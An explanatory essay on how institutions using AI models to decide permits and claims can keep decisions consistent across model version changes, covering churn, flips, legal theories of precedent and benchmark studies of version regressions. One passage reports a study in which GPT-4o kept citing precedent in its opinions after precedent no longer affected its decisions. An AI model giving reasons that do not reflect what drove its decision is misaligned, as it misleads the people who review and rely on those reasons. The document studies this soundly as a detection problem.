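# Keeping AI decisions consistent when the model behind an institution changes

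## What changes when an institution replaces its AI model

Courts, benefit offices, lenders and dispute services have begun to use AI models to decide cases or prepare decisions. These institutions last for decades and their rules often stand for years, but AI providers release new models every few months and withdraw old ones. A new model may decide a case differently from its predecessor even when the law and the facts are the same, and the institution then has to answer for both decisions.

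Suppose a licensing office issues permits to heating engineers. Its rules, which it will keep for ten years, require "two years of relevant experience", and an AI model approves or refuses each application. In March, an engineer applies with fourteen months of work in houses and ten months on ships' boilers. The model counts the work at sea and approves her. In June, the office moves to a newer version of the model. In September, a former shipmate applies with the same record, and the new version refuses him because it does not count work on ships' boilers as relevant. Nobody amended the rule or decided that this work should stop counting. The office will replace its model many more times before the ten years are up.

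Waiting for a final model would not help. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a simulated war crimes appeal. Some readers told them to hold off until a "final" model existed. They replied that they strongly suspect no such model will ever exist, short of a superintelligence, and that judges and arbitrators already use current models.

### Four sources of different outcomes

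The switch in June is only one possible explanation for the shipmate's refusal. The model might have answered differently on a second try. The office might have reworded the prompt (the instructions it sends with each application) or changed the software around the model. The law or the facts might also differ after all, for example because of a new regulation or a missing certificate.

A single version of a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, because it picks its words partly by chance. This variation is easy to underrate, since most people expect a computer program to give the same answer twice. Setting the model's temperature, which controls the amount of chance, to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US appeals on which the judges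 had split and put each one to three models twenty times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These models are now old and the cases were chosen to be hard, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would change its answer on a routine permit. Answers seem to vary in close cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev graded the same tasks five times, and the only verdicts that changed were ones to which it gave roughly even odds.

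An institution may be unable to lower its model's temperature setting. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the parameter as removed from the October 2026 interface version. Where the setting exists, lowering it may still leave some inconsistency. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), moving GPT-4.1-mini from temperature one to zero cut its verdict flip rate from 13.9% to 7.9%.

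Rewording a prompt also changes a model's decisions, by more than chance alone would explain. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 AI judges the same items under two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. It also repeated each instruction word for word to measure how often a judge's answers changed without any rewording. Beyond that baseline, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points on yes-or-no questions of fact, and by 18.1 points when the judge had to rate a summary from one to five. An office that has its model score applications on a scale would probably see more of this inconsistency than one that asks for a yes or no. Larger changes in phrasing reduce consistency further. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of legal language, using several phrasings, some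 of them with a negation. In all but 9 of the 2,070 pairings of model and scenario, the model gave both answers across the phrasings.

Surrounding software includes anything else the office's system feeds to the model, such as past decisions retrieved for comparison. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), approval decisions shifted toward the recorded outcomes of close past cases in four of seven models. The surrounding software also includes the provider's own systems. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took in images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. That advice would have applied to a licensing office that submits scanned certificates.

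A change in the law or the facts ought to alter outcomes, so an office has to rule that out before it blames the model. Consistency between versions concerns only the differences caused by the change of version. To isolate them, the office would keep the rules, the file, the prompt and the software fixed and run each version on the file several times. If the old version approves the shipmate in nine runs out of ten and the new one in two, something has changed, but counts of six and five probably reflect no change. A difference larger than the model's own variation from run to run is called a reliable change. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows this concept from clinical psychology, where it is used to tell whether a patient has really improved.

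Outside a laboratory, an institution can rarely change the model and keep everything else the same. A new version can reject a setting that the old one accepted, such as temperature, so the office must change its software before it can switch. The effect of past cases on approvals also differed in size even between models of the same family, so *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* recommends measuring it again whenever the model changes.

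### How providers name and withdraw versions

A model version is one fixed release of a model. Its snapshot is an identifier that refers only to that release and usually includes a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 from the AI company Anthropic. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. For example, OpenAI moved its alias chat-latest to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026 and said it would keep doing so regularly. An office that uses an alias can therefore start making decisions with a different model version without anyone there changing the system.

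An undated model name can refer to either an alias or a fixed snapshot. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that Anthropic has left dates out of model names since the Claude 4.6 generation, and that a name such as claude-opus-5 now identifies a fixed snapshot.

Aliases also make it harder to find out later which version decided a case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* called Jev by an alias and did not log which version answered in its main runs. It did log the version in a separate test on the same day, where all 2,250 requests went to version 1.13.0, so the main runs probably used that version too. If the licensing office were asked a year later which version refused the shipmate, it might have no such test to consult.

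Version pinning means setting a system to call one named snapshot of a model until the institution chooses to change it. Pinning fixes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, but the provider can still change the software around the model. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but warns that updates to its request routing, safety filters or sampling can occasionally cause minor differences in behavior.

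Deprecation is the provider's notice that it will withdraw a model. A deprecated model still works until its retirement, when the provider makes it unavailable. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for its public models. OpenAI, which calls the last stage "shutdown", gives at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. For an institution with a ten-year rule, pinning a model version usually only postpones the switch. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot, for example, is dated September 2025, and Anthropic retired it on 30 November 2026.

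### Churn and flips

The simplest measure of what a switch does is churn, the share of cases on which two versions give different decisions, whichever of them is right. For versions A and B and a set of n cases,

$$C(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[A(x_i)\neq B(x_i)]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the versions decide case x<sub>i</sub> differently and 0 if they agree. In 2016 Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, gave the measure its name, together with an example that shows why accuracy cannot stand in for it.

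Suppose the old version decides 90% of cases correctly and the new one 91%. At best, the new version keeps every correct decision and corrects one error per hundred cases, so churn is 1%. At worst, it corrects all ten old errors per hundred cases but makes nine new ones, so churn is 19%. Accuracy rises by one percentage point either way. If the licensing office handles 10,000 applications a year, the switch changes the result for between 100 and 1,900 applicants. If the two versions' errors were statistically independent, churn would be 17.2%, close to the top of the range.

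*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn, the share of cases on which two models disagree, never exceeds the sum of their error rates, and concludes that churn cannot be inferred from accuracy. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images.

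A disagreement is a negative flip if the old version got the case right and the new version gets it wrong, and a positive flip if the reverse is true. For the example of 90% and 91%, the table shows the number of cases per hundred, first when churn is lowest and then when it is highest.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | Both right: 90 or 81 | Negative flip: 0 or 9 |
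| **Old version wrong** | Positive flip: 1 or 10 | Both wrong: 9 or 0 |

Where the only decisions are approve and refuse, churn is the number of positive flips plus negative flips, while the gain in accuracy is positive flips minus negative flips. A one-point gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show how many decisions changed. High churn also makes the improvement harder to confirm. Cormier and colleagues calculate that showing the new version is better would require checking ten of the changed decisions in the best case and almost a thousand in the worst.

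Published flip rates aren't always directly comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. Yan and colleagues count negative flips as a share of all cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts them as a share of the cases the old version got right. The nine negative flips in the table are 9% by the first method and 10% by the second, and the gap is wider when the old version is less accurate.

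Churn is much easier to measure than flips because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. The office can run last year's applications through both versions and count the disagreements. To sort those disagreements into positive and negative flips, someone has to decide which applicants deserved a permit.

### What an institution may want to keep constant

"Consistency" can refer to at least four things: the outcome of each case, the overall approval rate, the reasons the institution gives, and the rule it applies. Replacing the model can preserve one and change another.

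The approval rate is the easiest measure to monitor but the least informative for an applicant, who cares about their own outcome. Suppose the old and new versions each approve 70 of 100 applicants, but the new one denies ten whom the old one approved and approves ten others in their place. The approval rate is unchanged, but churn, the share of applicants whose decision changes, is 20%. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, give the example of a lender whose updated model denies a loan that the earlier one would have granted, even though the new model is more accurate on average.

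The reasons given for a decision can change even when the decision doesn't. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide their appeal as a legal formalist, who applies the law as written, and then as a legal realist, who also weighs policy and morality. It upheld the conviction every time, but its justification was legalistic under the first instruction and more policy-minded under the second. They changed the prompt rather than the model, but a new model version could also change the reasons in an office's refusal letters without changing the decisions.

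The opposite case is more troubling, since a model can keep giving the same reasons after the rule has stopped affecting its decisions. Posner and Saran gave the model a precedent that favored either upholding or overturning the conviction, and at first its decisions followed the precedent. They then added an instruction to take sympathy for the defendant into account. The precedent no longer made a detectable difference to the outcome, yet the model still cited precedent in 89% of its opinions. Anyone who read only the opinions would have concluded that it was applying the law as before. Swapping the precedent and checking whether the decision changed exposed the problem, and an office could test a new version in the same way, by altering one fact in a file. Assessing the quality of the reasons would not have been enough either. In the study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, a legal expert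 reviewed pairs of opposite answers from a single model and found none of the analysis unsound, because the model had only weighed the arguments differently.

The rule and the single outcome can also conflict. If "relevant experience", properly read, never included ships' boilers, the old version made a mistake in March and the refusal in September is a positive flip. An office that insists on equal outcomes will then repeat its error. If the phrase does include them, the refusal is a negative flip and the shipmate has a clear reason to complain. But the phrase may well allow either reading. Then there is no correct answer to count flips against, and the office has to decide whether the permit it gave in March is itself a reason to give another in September.

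## Reasons for a later decision-maker to follow an earlier one

English courts have ruled on a complaint much like the shipmate's. The legal scholar Adam Perry starts from that case in *Consistency in Administrative Law* (2023). Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey were serving life sentences for murder when, eighteen years after the crime, it emerged that the police had fabricated the evidence against them. A statute entitled both men to compensation and required the assessor who set the amount to take their other convictions into account. Sir David Calcutt assessed Robinson's claim and deducted 10% for his long criminal record. Lord Brennan assessed Hickey's and deducted 25%, although Hickey's record was no worse.

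Hickey challenged the deduction in *O'Brien v Independent Assessor*. The trial judge thought it beyond dispute that a single assessor would not have made such different deductions, but he decided the matter on the ground that 25%, taken alone, was a reasonable figure. The Court of Appeal and, in 2007, the House of Lords rejected Hickey's appeals, so both deductions stood. Lord Bingham added that an assessor was "not entitled" to follow a previous decision that he considered wrong.

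Perry tentatively concludes that Hickey should have won. His argument leaves aside promises and policies. If Lord Brennan had promised a 10% deduction, Hickey could have relied on the promise under the English doctrine of legitimate expectations. If the licensing office had published a guideline that work on ships' boilers counts, the shipmate could complain that the office had broken its own policy. Perry asks the harder question of whether an earlier decision binds a later official who never promised anything and thinks that decision was wrong.

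### Strong, moderate and weak fairness

The usual reason to follow an earlier decision is that fairness requires an institution to treat like cases alike. Perry counts two cases as alike if they share a fact pattern, and considers three ways of stating the principle.

Under the strong principle, an earlier decision gives a decisive reason to decide a similar case the same way. Perry rejects this because it would require officials to repeat mistakes. For example, if Calcutt's 10% was too low, Lord Brennan should not have copied it.

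Under the moderate principle, the earlier decision is one reason among others, and stronger reasons can outweigh it. Perry thinks even this gives the earlier decision too much weight, because the imprisonment of Robinson, who was innocent, was no reason at all to imprison Hickey, who was equally innocent. In *Precedent and Fairness*, a companion article about courts, Perry (2023) adds that when the arguments for the two sides are almost balanced, even a slight reason to repeat an earlier mistake could tip the later case the wrong way.

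The strong principle could be limited to generous mistakes, so that if someone in an earlier, similar case got more than they deserved, later people would get the same. Perry objects that in most civil cases generosity to one party is harshness to the other. This objection applies less well to a licensing office, since the shipmate has no opponent, but generosity there may still harm others. If work at sea does not prepare an engineer for domestic boilers, each further permit puts more households at risk.

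The weak principle, which Perry accepts, applies only if the earlier decision was correct. Suppose an immigration officer ought to refuse two identical visa applications but refuses only one. The refused applicant can't say the refusal was wrong, but can fairly object that someone with an identical application was treated better. The weak principle accounts for that objection without requiring anyone to repeat an error.

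### The fairness bonus

Perry argues that the weak principle can be useful even though it only favors decisions that are correct anyway, because officials don't know for certain which decisions are correct. A later official may wrongly believe that an earlier one was mistaken.

Perry compares the choice to picking one of two closed boxes. One holds $100 and the other is empty, but you don't know which. If you pick the right-hand box and it holds the money, you get another $50. The right-hand box is worth $75 on average and the left-hand one $50, so the bonus decides the choice even though you get it only if you pick the winning box. The same reasoning applies to an official who is no more likely to be right than a predecessor. Following the earlier decision and departing from it are equally likely to be correct, but following it, if correct, also brings what Perry calls the "fairness bonus"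 of having treated like cases alike.

Perry concludes that an official should decide a case as an earlier official decided a like one, unless the later official is more likely to be correct. Disagreeing with the earlier decision is not enough to show that. Calcutt and Brennan had both chaired the Bar, had comparable careers, and had the same information about the murder and the two men's records. Perry sees no reason to think Brennan was the better judge, so in his view Brennan should have deducted 10%. Perry would also have courts enforce the rule. The claimant would have to show that the cases were alike, and the official would then have to produce evidence of being more likely to be right. Without such evidence, the court would treat the two officials as equally likely to be right, and the claimant would win.

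*Precedent and Fairness* puts the comparison into a formula. Let p<sub>E</sub> and p<sub>L</sub> be the chances that the earlier and the later decision-maker are right, C the value of a correct decision and F the value of a fair one. The later decision-maker should follow the earlier decision when

$$p_L\,C<p_E\,(C+F)$$

If both decision-makers are equally likely to be right, following the earlier one is better whenever fairness has any value. It can also be better when the later one is somewhat more likely to be right. If the later one has a 0.6 chance of being right and the earlier one 0.4, following is still better as long as fairness is worth more than half as much as correctness. Perry thinks fairness plausibly matters that much, but admits he has no proper argument for it.

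### Two model versions that disagree

Perry writes about people and doesn't discuss AI. Extending his formula to model versions requires giving up his premise that a court's ability does not quickly improve. He assumes this because the number of judges, their education and their time to deliberate stay about the same from year to year. AI models do improve quickly, so a licensing office can't presume that its old and new versions are equals. But it can run both versions on the same files, which compares them far more directly than anyone could compare Calcutt with Brennan.

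When the only possible decisions are approve and refuse, and one of them is correct, two versions that disagree can't both be right or both be wrong. The chance that the new version is right in a disputed case is then its share of the flips:

$$q=\frac{\text{positive flips}}{\text{positive flips}+\text{negative flips}}$$

Suppose the switch that raises accuracy from 90% to 91% on 10,000 applications a year changes 500 decisions, 300 from wrong to right and 200 from right to wrong. When the two versions disagree, the new one is then right only 60% of the time. The old version, which is also usually right, would have approved the shipmate, so his is one of these cases. A manager who took the new version's 91% accuracy as the chance that it is right about him would overestimate that chance.

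The same gain in accuracy can produce very different values of q:

| Changed decisions | Positive flips | Negative flips | New version right in disputed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| 1,900 | 1,000 | 900 | 53% |

In general, q equals one half plus the gain in accuracy divided by twice the churn. If the new version is more accurate overall, it is therefore right in more than half of the disputed cases. Putting q and 1 − q into Perry's formula, the office should prefer the new version's answer only when

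$$q>\frac{C+F}{2C+F}$$

The threshold is 50% if fairness has no weight, 60% if it has half the weight of correctness, and 67% if the two have equal weight. At the 60% threshold, the new version should prevail only if churn is less than five times the gain in accuracy.

So the value of fairness, which Perry leaves open, matters a great deal for software. He argues to readers who doubt the weak principle that even if it has only one chance in a thousand of being true, an official who is exactly as reliable as a predecessor loses nothing by following the earlier decision. That argument works only when the two are equally reliable. If two versions of a model differ in accuracy, such a small chance would raise the threshold only a fraction of a percentage point above 50%, and the more accurate version would nearly always prevail.

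An average over all disputed cases can also hide a lower accuracy rate in cases like a particular applicant's. Suppose 100 of the 500 changed decisions depend on work at sea, and 30 of those are positive flips and 70 are negative. The new version is then right in 30% of the disputes about work at sea and in 67.5% of the others. The office should keep the old version's answer for the shipmate, even though the new version is more accurate overall.

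To find q, reviewers need to examine only the 500 files on which the versions disagree, instead of all 10,000. A small sample of those 500 won't be enough. If reviewers check 100 and side with the new version in 60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the office can't tell whether q exceeds 60%.

The calculation fails when there are more than two possible answers, because both versions can then be wrong. A deduction for a criminal record, for example, could be any percentage. Suppose that, in 100 disputed awards, the new version is right in 30, the old one in 20 and neither in 50. The new version is usually wrong but still does better than the old one, so the office would have to compare the two success rates instead of checking whether one exceeds a half. Counting answers as right or wrong also ignores how far off they are. If the correct deduction were 12%, a version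 that answered 10% would do much less harm than one that answered 25%.

It also fails when both answers are acceptable, as they may be if "relevant experience" can reasonably include or exclude ships' boilers. Perry's formula still gives an answer in this case. Either decision is certain to be correct, so fairness is the only reason to prefer one, and the fact that the engineer got a permit in March becomes a reason to give the shipmate one in September.

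The hardest case is when the reviewers disagree about what the rule means. The share of flips then measures only how often the new version agrees with whichever reviewers the office chose. Perry would treat the two sides as equally likely to be right when there is no evidence either way, though he concedes that this principle is too simple as it stands. This principle would favor whichever version the office happened to use first, so if the office had started with the newer model, the same reasoning would have protected the refusals.

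### Other grounds for consistency

Besides fairness between applicants, another reason to stand by earlier decisions is that people rely on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, individuals normally feel free to reconsider what they decided before, unless someone has relied on it or come to expect the same again. Reliance matters just as much when the decision-maker is software, because it concerns the people affected. The engineer who got her permit in March may have left her job at sea and bought a van. If the new version refuses to renew the permit, she loses more than a first-time applicant would. The shipmate has a weaker claim of this kind, unless he knew about her permit and made plans because of it.

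Predictability also matters, and changes of model may threaten it more than changes of judge do. Perry's main example is a pair of US Supreme Court cases, decided four years apart, on nearly identical abortion laws. Seven of the eight judges who heard the first case also heard the second, and the Court followed its earlier decision although most of its members thought it wrong. Replacing a model is more like replacing all the judges at once. Anyone who advises applicants would have to learn how the new version decides, unless it followed the earlier decisions.

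Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that the maxim of treating like cases alike is almost empty, because any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, and somebody has to decide which respects count. The engineer and the shipmate have the same record, but identical cases are rare, and the next applicant may have worked on factory boilers. Schauer therefore thinks that precedent mostly requires decision-makers to ignore real differences, for the sake of stability, predictability, restraint on the decision-maker and the coherence of the law. If the new version of the software also judges which past cases resemble the present one, the office can follow every precedent and still reach different outcomes, because the new version may find factory boilers different from ships' boilers where the old version would have found them the same.

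The argument from arbitrary power changes most when the decision-maker is a model. Roberts's *In Search of Lost Reliance* observes that courts control neither the public purse nor the army and depend on how the public sees them. Stare decisis supports their legitimacy by constraining judges. A model version has no friends to favor or career to protect, so the person to constrain is whoever at the office chooses the version, writes the prompt and picks the date of the switch. An official who wanted to grant fewer permits could try several versions and adopt the strictest without changing the published rule. A duty to follow earlier decisions would limit that official's power.

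How well it would do so is uncertain. Schauer reports that, in most empirical studies, precedent rarely explains the US Supreme Court's decisions, although the Court's opinions cite many earlier cases. GPT-4o showed the same pattern in Posner and Saran's experiment.

### The case against following

Lord Bingham accepted that consistency is generally desirable, but he objected in *O'Brien* that the assessor's job was to award each man what he deserved. If Calcutt's deduction was too small, copying it would have given Hickey public money he had no right to. Foran (2020) defends this view in *Against Consistency as a Ground of Review*. Foran argues that equal treatment is not valuable in the common law simply because it is equal, and that whether two cases are alike depends on the proper aims of the public authority. On that approach, the engineer's permit would not settle the shipmate's application.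 The office would have to ask whether work on ships' boilers prepares someone to install heating safely.

Perry has a partial reply. His weak principle never favors a decision that was in fact wrong, while Lord Bingham was speaking of decisions that the assessor *considers* wrong, and the assessor may be mistaken. That is a good reason for an official to be modest, but it is less persuasive where Parliament has appointed a particular person to judge, because a claimant may reasonably expect that person's own judgment. No statute entitles the shipmate to the opinion of the model released in June, so the office can set that opinion aside more easily than Lord Brennan could set aside his own.

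The UK Supreme Court has since sided with Lord Bingham. Its *Press Summary* (2018) of the *Gallaher* case describes how a competition authority settled with several companies accused of breaking competition law, and mistakenly assured one of them that it would benefit if any of the others appealed successfully. When six companies won their appeals, the authority repaid that company's penalty but refused to repay Gallaher, which had settled without any such assurance. The Court held unanimously that the authority had acted lawfully, and that English administrative law has no distinct principle of equal treatment. Lord Briggs added that when an authority can avoid repeating a mistake only by treating parties less equally, it may choose whether to do so, as long as it acts lawfully and rationally.

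The ruling has limits. Wilberg (2020) argues in *A Duty of Consistency?* that it leaves intact the separate duty to follow one's own policy guidelines. Planning authorities in England may also depart from an earlier decision but can't ignore it. When they disagree with it, they must "grasp the intellectual nettle", a phrase from the case law quoted in Cornerstone Barristers' *‘Grasping the Nettle’*.

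Repeating errors also does more harm when software makes the decisions than when two assessors handle a few claims. In the example of 500 changed decisions, an office that followed the old version every time would avoid 200 new errors a year and keep 300 old ones. The harm could grow with each replacement. If the third version follows the second and the second follows the first, the oldest and probably least capable model still determines the outcome after ten years. Perry's argument would not support this, because he claims only that courts are equals over short or medium periods and without new evidence. He expects a court to depart from precedent when it has information that the earlier court lacked, or a better means of judging it, such as more time or a larger panel. The UK Supreme Court, which often sits with five judges, considers using more when someone asks it to depart from one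 of its own decisions.

The harm an error does depends partly on who else can correct it. *Relative Stare Decisis* (2025) uses the harm from errors to justify treating precedents about statutes differently from precedents about the constitution. The usual argument is that a court can more safely stand by a doubtful reading of a statute, because a legislature can overturn that reading by passing a new statute, whereas constitutions are hard to amend. A licensing office that writes its own rules is in an even easier position than a legislature. If it decides that ships' boilers should not count, it can amend the rule, announce a date and treat everyone who applies after that date alike. Until then, following the old version means granting some permits the office would rather not grant. The delay is harder to defend if the old version was too strict, since qualified engineers would still be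 refused work while the office redrafted its rule.

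## Benchmark experiments on answers that change between versions

Whether an office should keep its old model version or switch to the new one depends on how many decisions would change and how often the new version is right about them. Researchers have mostly studied this with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with an answer key. They give both versions the same questions and sort the changed answers into corrections and new mistakes. The questions rarely resemble a permit application, but their correct answers are not in dispute.

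### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In an early comparison that went viral in July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). In one test, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 labeled 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

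However, all 500 numbers were prime. The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a second test, on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", whether or not the number was prime. The model's behavior had changed, but the first test was no evidence that it had lost an ability.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. On all 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version called about 99% of them composite. The March version probably did better here than in the blog post's test because the new sample included easy composites, such as even numbers, while the post's sample excluded every number with a factor below 30. A licensing office could make the original mistake by testing a new version only on applicants who deserved a permit, since a version that approved everyone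 would get a perfect score.

Another of their tests, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, is more useful for estimating churn. GPT-4's accuracy fell about four points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of those changes may have been variation from run to run. Later researchers tried to separate that variation from real change by asking each question many times.

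### Ten runs per question

Cacioli, who borrowed the idea of reliable change from clinical psychology, gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 each on law, physics, psychology and economics, to two pairs of small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The pairs were Llama 3 and its successor Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and its successor Qwen 3. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 80,000 answers.

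In *Clinical significance* (1991), Jacobson and Truax proposed a reliable change index for psychotherapy, which divides the change in a patient's score by the typical size of a change due to measurement error alone. Cacioli replaces the patient with a question and the score with p, the share of the ten runs in which the model answers correctly:

$$\mathrm{RCI}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2+\mathrm{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}},\qquad \mathrm{SEM}=\mathrm{SD}\,\sqrt{1-r}$$

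SEM is the standard error of measurement for one version. It depends on SD, the spread of that version's scores across the questions, and on r, the reliability, which is high when half of the runs give nearly the same scores as the other half. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* explains that the standard formula assumes normally distributed errors. Under that assumption, an unchanged score would cross those limits only 5% of the time. For the Llama pair, the denominator was 0.085, so p had to move by at least 0.167. Ten runs allow only steps of 0.1, so a question had to gain or lose at least two right answers out of ten.

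Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. These gains were small, but Cacioli reports reliable changes on 21.3% of all questions for Llama and 28.0% for Qwen. Qwen 3 did reliably better than Qwen 2.5 on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. For half of the questions that changed reliably between the Qwen versions, the score moved by at least nine runs in ten, so one version was nearly always right and the other nearly always wrong.

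The losses also clustered by subject. Qwen 3 gained in economics, physics and psychology but got worse at law, with about four reliable improvements for every five deteriorations. Llama 3.1 gained in law and got worse at physics. On this evidence, an institution that adopted Qwen 3 for legal questions because of its higher overall score would have made its answers worse.

Cacioli also checked how much an evaluator would miss by asking each question only once. For the Llama pair, single runs at temperature zero missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes they did show were not reliable.

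The models in this experiment had seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller and weaker than the models an institution would probably use today. Cacioli set aside questions on which both versions were always right or always wrong, which removed 52% of the questions for Llama and 67% for Qwen. Of the remaining questions, 62% changed reliably for Llama and 86% for Qwen. These figures are higher because they leave out the questions Cacioli set aside.

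The index is also weak in close cases. Cacioli uses one margin of error for all the questions in a pair, and that margin is small because the models gave the same verdict in all ten runs on most questions. Results vary much more on a question that a model gets right half the time. Two sets of ten coin tosses differ by two or more heads about half the time, so such a question would often count as reliably changed even if the model had not changed. Cacioli acknowledges that the single margin is an approximation, and reports that using separate margins for different levels of difficulty classified even more questions as reliably changed.

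A permutation test estimates how many changes to expect by chance. Researchers randomly shuffle the labels that record which version gave which answers, count the apparent changes, and repeat this many times. For Qwen, Cacioli found 306 improvements and 254 deteriorations. Shuffling produced up to 299 changes in each direction in 95% of trials, so the improvements barely exceeded the range expected by chance and the deteriorations fell within it.

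For Llama, the limit for chance was 229 changes in each direction. Cacioli lists 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, both above the limit, but together they make up 29.6% of the questions, which contradicts the reported churn of 21.3%. Churn of 21.3% would mean about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both within the limit.

The shuffling was also "block-level", which probably means that each question's ten runs stayed together. Shuffling whole blocks can turn an improvement into a deterioration but can't remove the change, so it tests whether changes in one direction outweigh those in the other, not how many changes were noise. Noise is unlikely to explain scores that moved by nine runs in ten, but the exact churn figures are uncertain, especially for Llama.

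### Fifty runs per question

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran a stricter experiment on three commercial OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). They used 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad math problems and 300 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions. In July and August 2026, each model answered each item fifty times. Only the model name in the request changed, as it would if an office replaced one pinned snapshot with another.

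Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably changed only if it passed two tests. The first was Fisher's exact test, which takes two counts, such as 45 right answers out of 50 and 30 out of 50, and gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the version made no difference. Because some of the hundreds of items would pass by luck, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes to 5%. The second test required the share of right answers to change by at least 20 percentage points. A rise from 25 right answers out of 50 to 35 would meet that threshold but fail Fisher's test, while Cacioli's experiment counted the equivalent rise, from 5 out of 10 to 7, as reliable.

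Their permutation test was stricter as well. They pooled each item's hundred answers from two versions, split them at random into two sets of fifty, and reran the whole classification. In at least 95% of the thousand repetitions, no item counted as changed.

The table shows results for the two consecutive switches and for a direct switch from GPT-5.4 to Sol. An item is "improved" if its share of correct answers reliably rose and "regressed" if that share reliably fell.

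| Switch | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Improved | Regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Math | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Math | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
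| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Math | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both improvements and regressions, which together make up 12% to 24% of the items. Halving the 20-point threshold adds at most two percentage points to the total in any row.

Xu and Wu summarize the results as gains of up to 7.3 points and regressions of up to 8.3%, but these figures come from different benchmarks. In math, accuracy rose by 7.3 points and 6.0% of the problems regressed. On instructions, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points and the regression rate was 8.3%.

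Changes can also cancel out over successive switches. In math, the answers to 23% of the problems changed reliably between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and 24% between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but only 15% between GPT-5.4 and Sol. An office that adopted every version would therefore have exposed its applicants to more changes than one that skipped GPT-5.5, although both would have ended up with Sol.

As in Cacioli's experiment, asking each question once would not have been enough. Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes across the nine rows. When they drew one answer at random from each version, 232 of those changes didn't show up, and 18 appeared to go in the wrong direction.

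The rates in a licensing office's own files would probably differ from these, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks with many questions that the models got right only some of the time. They rejected MMLU-Pro, the source of Cacioli's questions, because only 2 of the 30 questions they sampled met that condition. Routine applications that are easy for both versions would probably show less churn. The experiment also can't confirm Cacioli's finding about law, since only six of the knowledge questions covered that subject.

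### Wrong answers and wrong formats

Some of the regressions came mostly from formatting rather than the substance of the answers. Xu and Wu scored responses to the instruction prompts both strictly, as written, and loosely, after removing some superficial formatting differences. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, accuracy fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 points under loose scoring.

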